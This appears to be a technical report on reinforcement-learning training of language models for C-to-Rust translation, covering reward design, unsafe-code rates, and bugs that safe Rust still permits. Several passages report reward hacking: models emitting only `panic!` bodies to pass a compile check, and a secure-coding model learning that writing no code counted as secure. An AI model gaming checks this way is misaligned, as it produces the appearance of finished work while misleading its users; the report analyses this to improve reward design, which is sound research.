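| Reward | Compiled | Correct outputs | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation only | 97.9% | 0.0% | 45.9 |
| Alignment only | 58.6% | 39.8% | 65.8 |
| Both, equally weighted | 60.7% | 43.5% | 65.4 |
| Both, double weight on alignment | 60.8% | 40.8% | 66.5 |

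With only the compile reward, the model produced code that nearly always compiled and never worked. It had learned to write trivial outputs such as `panic!`. For the array function from earlier, such an output would look like this:

```rust
fn last(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    panic!()
}
```

The Rust compiler accepts a function body that never returns, because such a body cannot return the wrong type. Writing one requires no unsafe block and no information about the C program, such as ownership or array lengths. The selection argument considers only safe and unsafe translations, but a model under pressure to produce code that compiles can avoid translating at all. During the Bun port, a model did much the same without any special training when it was instructed to write code that compiled.

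Feng and colleagues don't report how much unsafe code the models trained with each reward produced. The model rewarded only for compilation would probably have had almost all its translations compile with hardly any unsafe code, so it would look like the best translator in the table if judged on those two figures alone.

They report that the final model, which used equal weights, wrote a smaller share of unsafe lines than the untrained model on three benchmarks: 0.3% instead of 1.0%, 0.5% instead of 1.3%, and 1.1% instead of 2.4%. Neither model wrote any on the fourth. The change reflects both stages of training, so it doesn't show what GRPO did by itself. Much of the code also didn't work. On CRUST-Bench, where the 0.5% figure comes from, 27 of the 100 projects compiled and 5 passed all their tests.

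### TRAVEL's training experiment

TRAVEL separates the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its training data came from contest programs. For each one, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B generated five test inputs, and the researchers recorded the C program's outputs. The same model then explored different sequences of reasoning steps leading to a Rust translation. Its prompts included rules such as preferring references over raw pointers where borrowing allows it.

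The researchers collected 16,639 samples in which both the C and the Rust passed the tests. They fine-tuned three smaller models on them, then trained the models further with GRPO. Half of the GRPO reward depends on running the translation. A translation that doesn't compile or passes no tests scores −1, and any other scores the share of tests it passes. The other half comes from a model that scores the reasoning, which was trained on the earlier search to recognize reasoning that tended to lead to correct code. Neither half includes a penalty for unsafe code.

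Supervised fine-tuning had a large effect on the Huawei and kernel functions. Compared with the plain prompt, compilation rose and the unsafe rate fell for every model on both sets. Over all 621 translations, the number that compiled rose from 70 to 223, and the number with unsafe code fell from 156 to 72. Adding GRPO gave these results:

| Code | Model | Compiled: before and after GRPO | Unsafe rate: before and after | Unsafe line rate: before and after |
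|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 49%, 49% | 11%, 5% | 1.88%, 0.67% |
| Huawei | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51%, 54% | 10%, 19% | 2.14%, 5.69% |
| Huawei | CodeGemma-7B | 35%, 39% | 7%, 3% | 1.15%, 0.29% |
| Kernel | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.04%, 40.19% | 9.35%, 10.28% | 2.18%, 1.91% |
| Kernel | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.12%, 38.32% | 27.10%, 24.30% | 5.50%, 4.14% |
| Kernel | CodeGemma-7B | 13.08%, 19.63% | 4.67%, 8.41% | 1.67%, 1.59% |

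The unsafe rate fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three, while the unsafe line rate fell in five. In total, GRPO increased the number of translations that compiled from 223 to 247, and the number with unsafe code rose from 72 to 73.

The exception is the 7B Qwen model on Huawei code, where nine more functions contained unsafe code after GRPO and the unsafe line rate more than doubled. The increase could be a real effect, but each comparison covers only about 100 functions, so a difference of nine could also be chance. The results don't support a general claim that reinforcement learning raises or lowers the unsafe rate.

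The researchers also tried removing each half of the reward. Without the reasoning score, slightly more contest programs compiled, but slightly fewer gave the right outputs. The researchers don't report unsafe rates for these versions or test results on Huawei and kernel code.

### Why training added so little unsafe code

The most likely explanation is that the models wrote hardly any unsafe code for GRPO to reinforce. After supervised fine-tuning, neither Qwen model wrote unsafe code for any of the 515 contest programs in the test set, and CodeGemma did so for only four. GRPO trained the models on programs from the same collection. This is close to the case in the selection arithmetic that starts at 0% and stays there.

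The models may have written slightly more unsafe code during training than in these tests, because GRPO needs varied samples, whereas in the tests the models always chose the most likely next word or symbol. But even if CodeGemma wrote unsafe code in 0.78% of its training samples, only about one in 16 groups of eight samples would contain any. In the other groups, the reward could not favour unsafe code over safe code.

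Unsafe code also has little advantage in contest programs, because a safe version that reads input and fills an array is usually easy to get to compile. The premise that unsafe translations compile more often is more plausible for kernel code, which TRAVEL did not use in training.

Supervised fine-tuning can also favor unsafe code, since the researchers kept only translations that passed tests. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which wrote the examples, had an unsafe rate of about 1% on contest programs even with a plain prompt. The smaller models were therefore trained on overwhelmingly safe examples, and they apparently continued to avoid unsafe code when translating kernel and Huawei code.

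Training on kernel functions could have the opposite effect. If the examples that compiled were mostly unsafe, fine-tuning would teach the model to write unsafe code, and reinforcement learning could then increase the share of unsafe code further. Neither DepTrans nor TRAVEL tested this. Both used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

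### What tests add to the reward

Tests catch trivial outputs. The table compares the rewards for four translations of one function, assuming that the function has tests and that a `panic!` passes none of them.

| Translation | Compilation-only reward | DepTrans's full reward | Test half of TRAVEL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct and unsafe | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only `panic!` | 1 | 1 | −1 |
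| Almost correct, one compiler error | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

DepTrans's full reward ranks a translation that only calls `panic!` above a real attempt with one compile error. If no translation in a group passed a test, GRPO would therefore favour the `panic!`. The model did not collapse into trivial outputs, presumably because many of its translations passed tests. TRAVEL gives both failures the same score, which removes the incentive to write `panic!` but also gives no credit for code that nearly compiles.

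None of these rewards distinguishes a correct safe translation from a correct unsafe one. Tests could favour the unsafe version. In the earlier array example, a raw-pointer translation of the out-of-bounds read may reproduce the C program's output, while the safe version panics and fails the test. TRAVEL's tests could contain such cases because their expected outputs come from running the C program. Tests can also penalise unsafe code, for example when a bad pointer crashes the program.

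*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a more frequent reward, which credits a coding agent after each step for reducing the number of reported errors. Zhang intends it to supplement a reward for completing the task. The implementation is for Python, but a Rust version would have the same problem as a reward for successful compilation. An agent could clear a borrow error by switching to raw pointers and get the same credit as for reorganising the code safely.

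### Bans and penalties

The simplest way to make the check distinguish safe from unsafe code is to compile every sample with `forbid(unsafe_code)`, which Intel uses for the safe part of its translations. Another option is to reduce the reward when a sample contains unsafe code. The two can have quite different effects in GRPO.

Take the earlier group of eight again, with two unsafe translations that compile, two safe ones that compile and four safe ones that fail. These are the advantages under three rules:

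| Rule | Unsafe, would compile without a ban | Safe, compiles | Safe, fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for compiling | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 for compiling, minus 0.5 if unsafe | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| 1 for compiling under a ban | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The penalty favors the safe translations that compile, but the unsafe ones that compile still have a positive advantage because they earn 0.5, while failures earn 0. If none of the six safe translations compiles, the two unsafe ones each get an advantage of +1.73, with or without the penalty. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so lowering the reward for both successes from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change their advantage. The penalty therefore has no effect on functions where the model has not yet found a safe version that compiles.

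With a ban on unsafe code, all eight samples in that group would get zero, and the model would learn nothing from the function. The ban avoids reinforcing unsafe code, but it also keeps the model from learning to translate the hardest C code. Functions that must read raw pointers from C callers could never pass, unless the training setup handles them separately.

A flat penalty also has no effect when all eight translations contain unsafe code, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged. A penalty that grows with the number of unsafe operations would still favour translations with fewer of them. It would also penalise unavoidable operations, but translations are compared only with others of the same function.

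In *PurpCode* (2025), models trained to write secure code learned that writing no code always counted as secure, so the researchers gave full reward for secure coding tasks only when the answer contained code. SecCoderX, the system in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), instead rewards code that stays close in length and structure to what the model wrote before training. A ban on unsafe Rust would need similar protection, because code that only calls `panic!` would satisfy it.

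A penalty may also have little effect because models rarely write the code it targets. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 40% of its reward for passing a security scan of Python code. In a pilot evaluation, every program from every model passed the scan, so that part of the score was always the same. A penalty for unsafe Rust would probably have as little effect on contest programs, where the models in TRAVEL wrote almost no unsafe code.

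### Unsafe code during training

No published training run appears to record how the unsafe rate changes during training. The figures for DepTrans and TRAVEL compare finished models. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also includes the share of unsafe code in its evaluation, but its training uses Rust code, debugging examples and paired solutions to programming problems, with no compile reward.

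*Training a Rust 1.5B Coder LM with Reinforcement Learning (GRPO)*, by the software company Oxen.ai, offers a partial comparison from general Rust programming. It describes training a small Qwen model with rewards for code that compiles, has no Clippy warnings and passes tests. The model wrote its own tests, so it was also rewarded for writing non-empty code and tests that contained real checks. The share of programs that compiled rose from 61% to 80%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 22% to 37%. Oxen.ai logged the outputs throughout training but did not measure unsafe code. The logs could be searched for it, but the model probably had little reason to write any because the tasks were adapted from Python exercises.

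A direct test would need C code, such as kernel functions, that the starting model translates into both safe and unsafe Rust. Researchers would record each translation's source function, whether it compiles, whether it passes the tests, and how many unsafe operations it contains. They could then compare the pass rates of safe and unsafe translations of the same function, and check whether the unsafe share rises during training when unsafe translations pass more often.

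## What code without unsafe blocks still leaves unchecked

A translation with no unsafe blocks can still give wrong answers, stop partway through a job or let an attacker overwrite a file. People use "safe" for three different properties. The first is having no unsafe blocks, which the compiler can enforce. The second is soundness, which means that no use of the code from safe Rust can cause undefined behaviour. The third is correctness, which for a translation means keeping the C program's required behaviour.

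### Free of unsafe blocks, sound and correct

Here is the array function again, with a new mistake:

```rust
fn last(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    a[0]
}
```

This code has no unsafe block, and it is sound because Rust checks the index, but it returns the first element instead of the last. In a more extreme case, a model rewarded only for code that compiles learned to write functions that just call `panic!`.

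The next example comes from GNU Coreutils, where a function called `dot_or_dotdot` checks whether a file name is `.` or `..`. Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues (2026), in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, print the version that C2SaferRust produced. In outline, it looks like this:

```rust
fn dot_or_dotdot(file_name: *const c_char) -> bool {
    let c_str = unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(file_name) };
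    /* safe code that examines the string */
}
```

C2Rust had declared the function `unsafe`, which made callers responsible for passing a valid pointer. C2SaferRust removed the keyword from the signature, but the function still relies on the pointer being valid. The program works if every existing caller passes a valid one, but the function is unsound, like the earlier `read` function. Tadesse and colleagues recommend keeping the keyword on such functions unless the function itself makes the operation safe.

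Code can also repeat a use-after-free without touching invalid memory. This can happen in an arena, the design described earlier that links nodes by array index:

```rust
let mut nodes = vec![Node { name: "alice" }, Node { name: "bob" }];
let owner = 1;                        // the owner is bob
nodes[1] = Node { name: "carol" };    // bob leaves, carol gets his slot
println!("{}", nodes[owner].name);    // prints "carol"
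```

The borrow checker would reject the third line if `owner` were a reference to Bob's node, but it doesn't track indices, which are just numbers. The program always reads a valid `Node`, so an attacker can't use the mistake to corrupt memory as in C. But if the array held a file server's users, Carol would now own Bob's files. A common remedy is to give each slot a counter that goes up whenever the slot is reused, and to store the expected count with the index, so that a stale index is caught when the counts don't match.

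The table adds two functions from earlier sections: the version of `last` that hides a raw pointer behind a safe signature, and the standard library's function for splitting an array.

| Code | No unsafe block | Sound | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `last` returning `a[0]` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stale index into `nodes` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `last` with a hidden raw pointer | No | No | Yes, for valid arguments |
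| Library function that splits an array | No | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer who reads only the unsafe blocks can miss memory errors caused by safe code. Suppose a type stores a raw pointer and a length, and an unsafe block reads everything up to that length. If a safe method of the same type makes the length one too large, the block will read out of bounds, although the faulty line needs no `unsafe`. The reviewer has to check all the code that can change the length.

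### Putting old vulnerabilities back into `mujs`

Reboot's translation of the JavaScript interpreter `mujs` gives direct evidence that removing unsafe code makes a program safer. Interpreters often run untrusted scripts, and a memory error can let a script take over the program. Wang and colleagues took the latest C version of `mujs`, reintroduced 20 past vulnerabilities, and had Reboot translate the result into Rust without unsafe blocks. The translation no longer had the heap buffer overflows, stack buffer overflows or use-after-free errors.

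A translator that follows C code closely can copy its faulty logic too, so translating a version with known faults is a better test than translating a repaired one. In safe Rust, that logic can't corrupt memory, but it can still cause a panic. If the translated program is an interpreter, for example, a script that makes it panic can take down a service that depends on it.

The case study covers one program. Reboot's ordinary translation of `mujs` failed a quarter of the hidden tests, so it was not a full replacement for the C version even though it was free from memory errors. Most of Reboot's six translations also had a median running time about 28% to 51% longer than the C program's, but the student translations showed that safe Rust doesn't have to be slower.

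### C vulnerabilities that survive

SafeTrans covers more ordinary flaws. Farrukh and colleagues ran ESBMC, a tool that explores the states a C program can reach up to some limit, on their 2,653 contest programs. It found 10,375 flaws, with at least one in about 70% of the programs. The table below lists the five most common kinds. Its last column follows from Rust's rules for code without unsafe blocks and was not measured.

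| Flaw in the C program | Instances | Same mistake in safe Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 3,258 | Panic, or no error if the buffer can grow |
| Array index out of bounds | 2,951 | Panic |
| Arithmetic overflow | 2,859 | Panic in a debug build, usually a wrong number in a release build |
| Null pointer dereference | 753 | The program must handle `None`, perhaps by panicking |
| Division by zero | 196 | Panic for integers |

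Farrukh and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of these. Many are probably harmless in a contest, where the problem statement limits the input. The researchers then ran three automatic checkers on the Rust translations, and the checkers reported nothing. They also examined some translations by hand for arithmetic overflow and null pointers.

Arithmetic overflows often remained after translation. For example, a function might multiply a width and a height stored as signed 32-bit integers. If both are 50,000, the correct product is 2,500,000,000, which is too large for the type, and an ordinary release build in Rust returns −1,794,967,296. This overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so the translation is a slight improvement, but the number is still wrong. If the program uses it as an array index, safe Rust will panic, while an unsafe block may read or write the wrong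 memory.

Rust has functions such as `checked_mul`, which returns `None` on overflow, but only 0.15% of the correct translations used any such function. The Rust consultancy corrode points out that a one-line build setting, `overflow-checks = true`, makes release builds panic on overflow too. A translator can't always switch it on without changing the code, because unsigned numbers in C wrap around by definition and hash functions often rely on this. The translation has to mark that wrapping as deliberate with functions such as `wrapping_mul`.

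The null-pointer crash that Farrukh and colleagues describe began as a mistake in a loop. GPT-4o was translating a B+ tree, a structure that keeps its entries in sorted order. To insert an entry, the C program first moves the later entries one place to the right, starting from the end:

```c
for (i = leaf->num_keys; i > insertion_point; i--)
```

GPT-4o wrote:

```rust
for i in ((*leaf).num_keys..insertion_point).rev()
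```

A Rust range counts upwards, and `rev` then reverses it, so the smaller number has to come first. With one entry in the leaf and a new one going in at position 0, the range runs from 1 to 0 and is empty. The loop therefore moves nothing, and the second slot keeps its null pointer. A later search follows that pointer in unsafe code, and the program crashes. If the slots had been `Option` values instead of raw pointers, the same wrong range would have lost an entry or caused a panic, but not a memory error.

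### Panics, threads and speed in Coreutils

Removing unsafe code can also introduce problems that the C program didn't have. Tadesse and colleagues looked for such problems in four Rust versions of each of seven Coreutils programs. Three versions came from C2Rust, C2SaferRust and TranslationGym, and the fourth was the handwritten one from the uutils project. TranslationGym uses a language model to translate the C directly, one function at a time, with compiler errors and test results as feedback. They collected warnings from Clippy and from GPT-4o, which they prompted to review the code, and sorted the warnings into 18 categories.

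GPT-4o's warnings about memory safety were most frequent in the C2Rust and C2SaferRust versions. They were less frequent in the TranslationGym version, but still more frequent than in the handwritten code. Tadesse and colleagues conclude that as the newer methods remove unsafe patterns, they often make the code slower and introduce panic risks and thread-safety problems.

The function `xrealloc`, which resizes a block of memory, illustrates the panic risks. According to a comment in TranslationGym's version, a request for zero bytes should return `None`, the counterpart of a null pointer in C, but the code below the comment panics. C2SaferRust's version returns a null pointer when given a null pointer and a size of zero. This lets the caller decide what to do but leaves it with a raw pointer.

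The evidence on threads and speed is weaker. The study's thread-safety examples are mutable globals that C2Rust carried over from the C program. These would cause trouble if several threads used them, but they don't show that a translator introduced a new fault. The researchers assessed speed by counting warnings about slow code and did not time the programs.

They also counted warnings per thousand lines, so a shorter program with the same number of warnings gets a higher rate. The seven C2Rust versions total about 65,000 lines, TranslationGym's about 23,000 and the handwritten ones about 10,000. If each set had 100 warnings about panics, TranslationGym's rate would be nearly three times C2Rust's, and the handwritten code's more than six times. Some of the apparent trade-off may therefore come from the shorter code.

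Clippy reported no panic risks or thread-safety problems in any version. It is designed mainly for ordinary Rust and misses many faults in code that resembles C. For one function that returns a pointer to a mutable global, Clippy flagged only missing documentation, while GPT-4o identified the thread-safety problem. The drop in Clippy warnings that *ENCRUST* reports for its translations is therefore weak evidence about these risks.

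Another function in the study, `set_program_name`, has faults that neither count captures. GNU programs use it to set the name that appears in their error messages. During development, a program may run from a path such as `/tmp/.libs/lt-cat`, and the C function shortens this to `cat`. C2SaferRust's version contains this test:

```rust
let slash = /* the text after the last '/' in the path */;
if slash.len() >= 7 && slash.ends_with("/.libs/") {
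```

The text after the last slash can't contain a slash, so the condition is never true and the name is never shortened. Correcting the condition would expose a worse fault. The code inside the `if` saves a pointer to the shortened name in a global variable. If the path contains invalid UTF-8, that name is part of a temporary string, which Rust frees when the function returns. Printing a later error message would read freed memory. The function's signature is safe, and C2SaferRust's translations passed all their tests.

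Rust code written by people can also panic. GPT-4o flagged panic risks in the handwritten translations, and *Towards Fixing Panic Bugs for Real-world* (2024) reports that crashes from panics account for more than half of the bugs in Rust's own compiler.

### Vulnerabilities that have nothing to do with memory

According to corrode, the largest group of bugs found in an audit of the Rust Coreutils involved file paths. A program checks a path in one system call, for example to see who owns a file, and then acts on the same path in another. Between the two calls, an attacker who can write to a parent directory can replace part of the path with a symbolic link that redirects it to another file. If the program runs with administrator rights, it may then delete or overwrite a file that the attacker could not change directly.

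Rust's most convenient file functions make this mistake easy because they take a path and look it up again on each call. The borrow checker tracks references inside the program, not changes that other processes make to the disk. These bugs are why Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`.

A logic error can be as serious as a memory error. OpenNET's *Уязвимости в Rust-библиотеках zip-rs и librsvg* (2026) describes a flaw in zip-rs, a Rust library with about 10 million downloads a week. A ZIP archive describes its files both in a central list and in a header in front of each file. The library used the central list to show the contents but gave priority to the headers when extracting the files. An attacker could therefore build an archive that appeared to contain a harmless document but extracted as a malicious program. The flaw received the maximum severity score, 10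 out of 10.

*How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) gives the simpler example of a website whose developers forget to restrict the administrators' page to administrators. No compiler rule in Rust or C would catch that mistake.

### The unsafe code underneath

Safe Rust relies on unsafe code in the standard library. According to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, the library has about 7,500 unsafe functions and 3,000 safe functions that contain unsafe code.

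Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities to find the library bugs that Bae described in November 2026, some of which safe code alone can trigger. Bae sorts them by what the unsafe code wrongly trusted:

- **Code that might panic.** A library function may run code supplied by its caller, such as a comparison during a sort. Suppose the library has just copied an element, so that two slots briefly claim to own the same value. If the caller's code panics at that moment, Rust cleans up and may free the value twice.
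- **Code that might be wrong.** A caller's type might announce ten items and then deliver twelve. If unsafe code reserves space for ten and never checks again, it writes past the end.
- **The underlying system.** An operating system call might report that it filled more of a buffer than it did. If the library believes the number, it hands the program memory that nobody has initialised.

The scenarios here are illustrations, not the bugs that FORGE found. Bae considers the first two patterns familiar but still difficult, and thinks the search tools have only recently become able to find bugs of the third kind. Rudra, an earlier tool that Bae helped build, also targeted the first two. Georgia Tech reports that Rudra found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs in a scan of 43,000 Rust packages, two of them in the standard library.

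Bugs in the Rust compiler can also let safe code read freed memory. Owen (2026) explains one such bug, reported in October, in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*. It lets safe code store a short-lived reference in a field declared for long-lived data. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that Anthropic's Claude had found a five-line safe program that reads freed memory through a different bug.

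These findings don't justify leaving a translation's own unsafe blocks in place. The Rust project says that exploiting the October bug requires deliberately malicious code, so a translator is unlikely to trigger it by accident. Many people look for bugs in the standard library, whereas an unsafe block in a translated program may be read only by its owner. Once the maintainers fix a library bug, every program rebuilt with the new version gets the fix. Researchers are also writing machine-checked proofs that parts of the standard library are free of certain errors, including out-of-bounds access and dangling pointers.

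### What Miri, fuzzing and differential testing can find

Miri is an interpreter for Rust programs that checks for undefined behaviour. It records whether each piece of memory has been freed and which pointers may use it, so it can report a read of freed memory that returns a plausible value, which an ordinary test would miss. It can also detect a `&mut` reference that overlaps a raw pointer, an error that a translator can introduce when translating legal C code. Rust's exact rules for such overlaps are still under development, and Miri can apply either of two proposals, Stacked Borrows or Tree Borrows.

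Miri checks only the code that a particular run reaches. It was one of the three checkers that reported nothing in SafeTrans's translations, probably because no test ran the faulty search in the B+ tree. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) notes that Miri also can't check foreign functions for bugs, which is a serious gap for a program that is still partly in C. The study ran Miri together with an interpreter for the compiled C code and found 46 cases of undefined or unwanted behaviour in 37 libraries, including one that the Rust Project maintains. Many broke the rules on overlapping pointers, though Tree Borrows allowed much more of the code than Stacked Borrows did.

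A fuzzer can try millions of inputs, but it detects a bug only if the failure is visible, usually as a crash. Translation to safe Rust helps because an out-of-bounds read that silently returned garbage in C now panics. Sherlock's *Rust Security & Auditing Guide* lists panics, integer edge cases and excessive memory use among the problems that fuzzing finds in Rust.

Differential testing runs the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and compares the results, as Google did with its GIF library. It can find wrong answers that cause no crash. But it uses the C program's output as the correct answer, so it misses bugs that both versions share. It also doesn't check how the Rust version produces its output, so it would pass the TRACTOR wrapper that bypassed its own safe function.

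The table assumes that a test reaches the faulty code.

| Fault | Miri | Fuzzing | Differential testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `last` returns the first element | No | No | Yes |
| Safe function receives an invalid pointer | Yes | If the program crashes | If the output changes |
| `&mut` reference overlaps a raw pointer | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| New bug with a stale index | No | No | If the output changes |
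| Overflow copied from C, overflow checks off | No | No | Rarely |
| Attacker changes a path between two calls | No | Rarely | Rarely |

Language models can look for some of the faults that these tools miss. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find logic bugs and reports that the simplest worked best. According to Faisal, one of the best was to have the model try to prove informally that a program is correct and treat each point where the proof fails as a possible bug. For a translation, the model would try to prove that a Rust function behaves the same as the C function on every valid input. With `set_program_name`, that proof would fail at the test for `/.libs/`.
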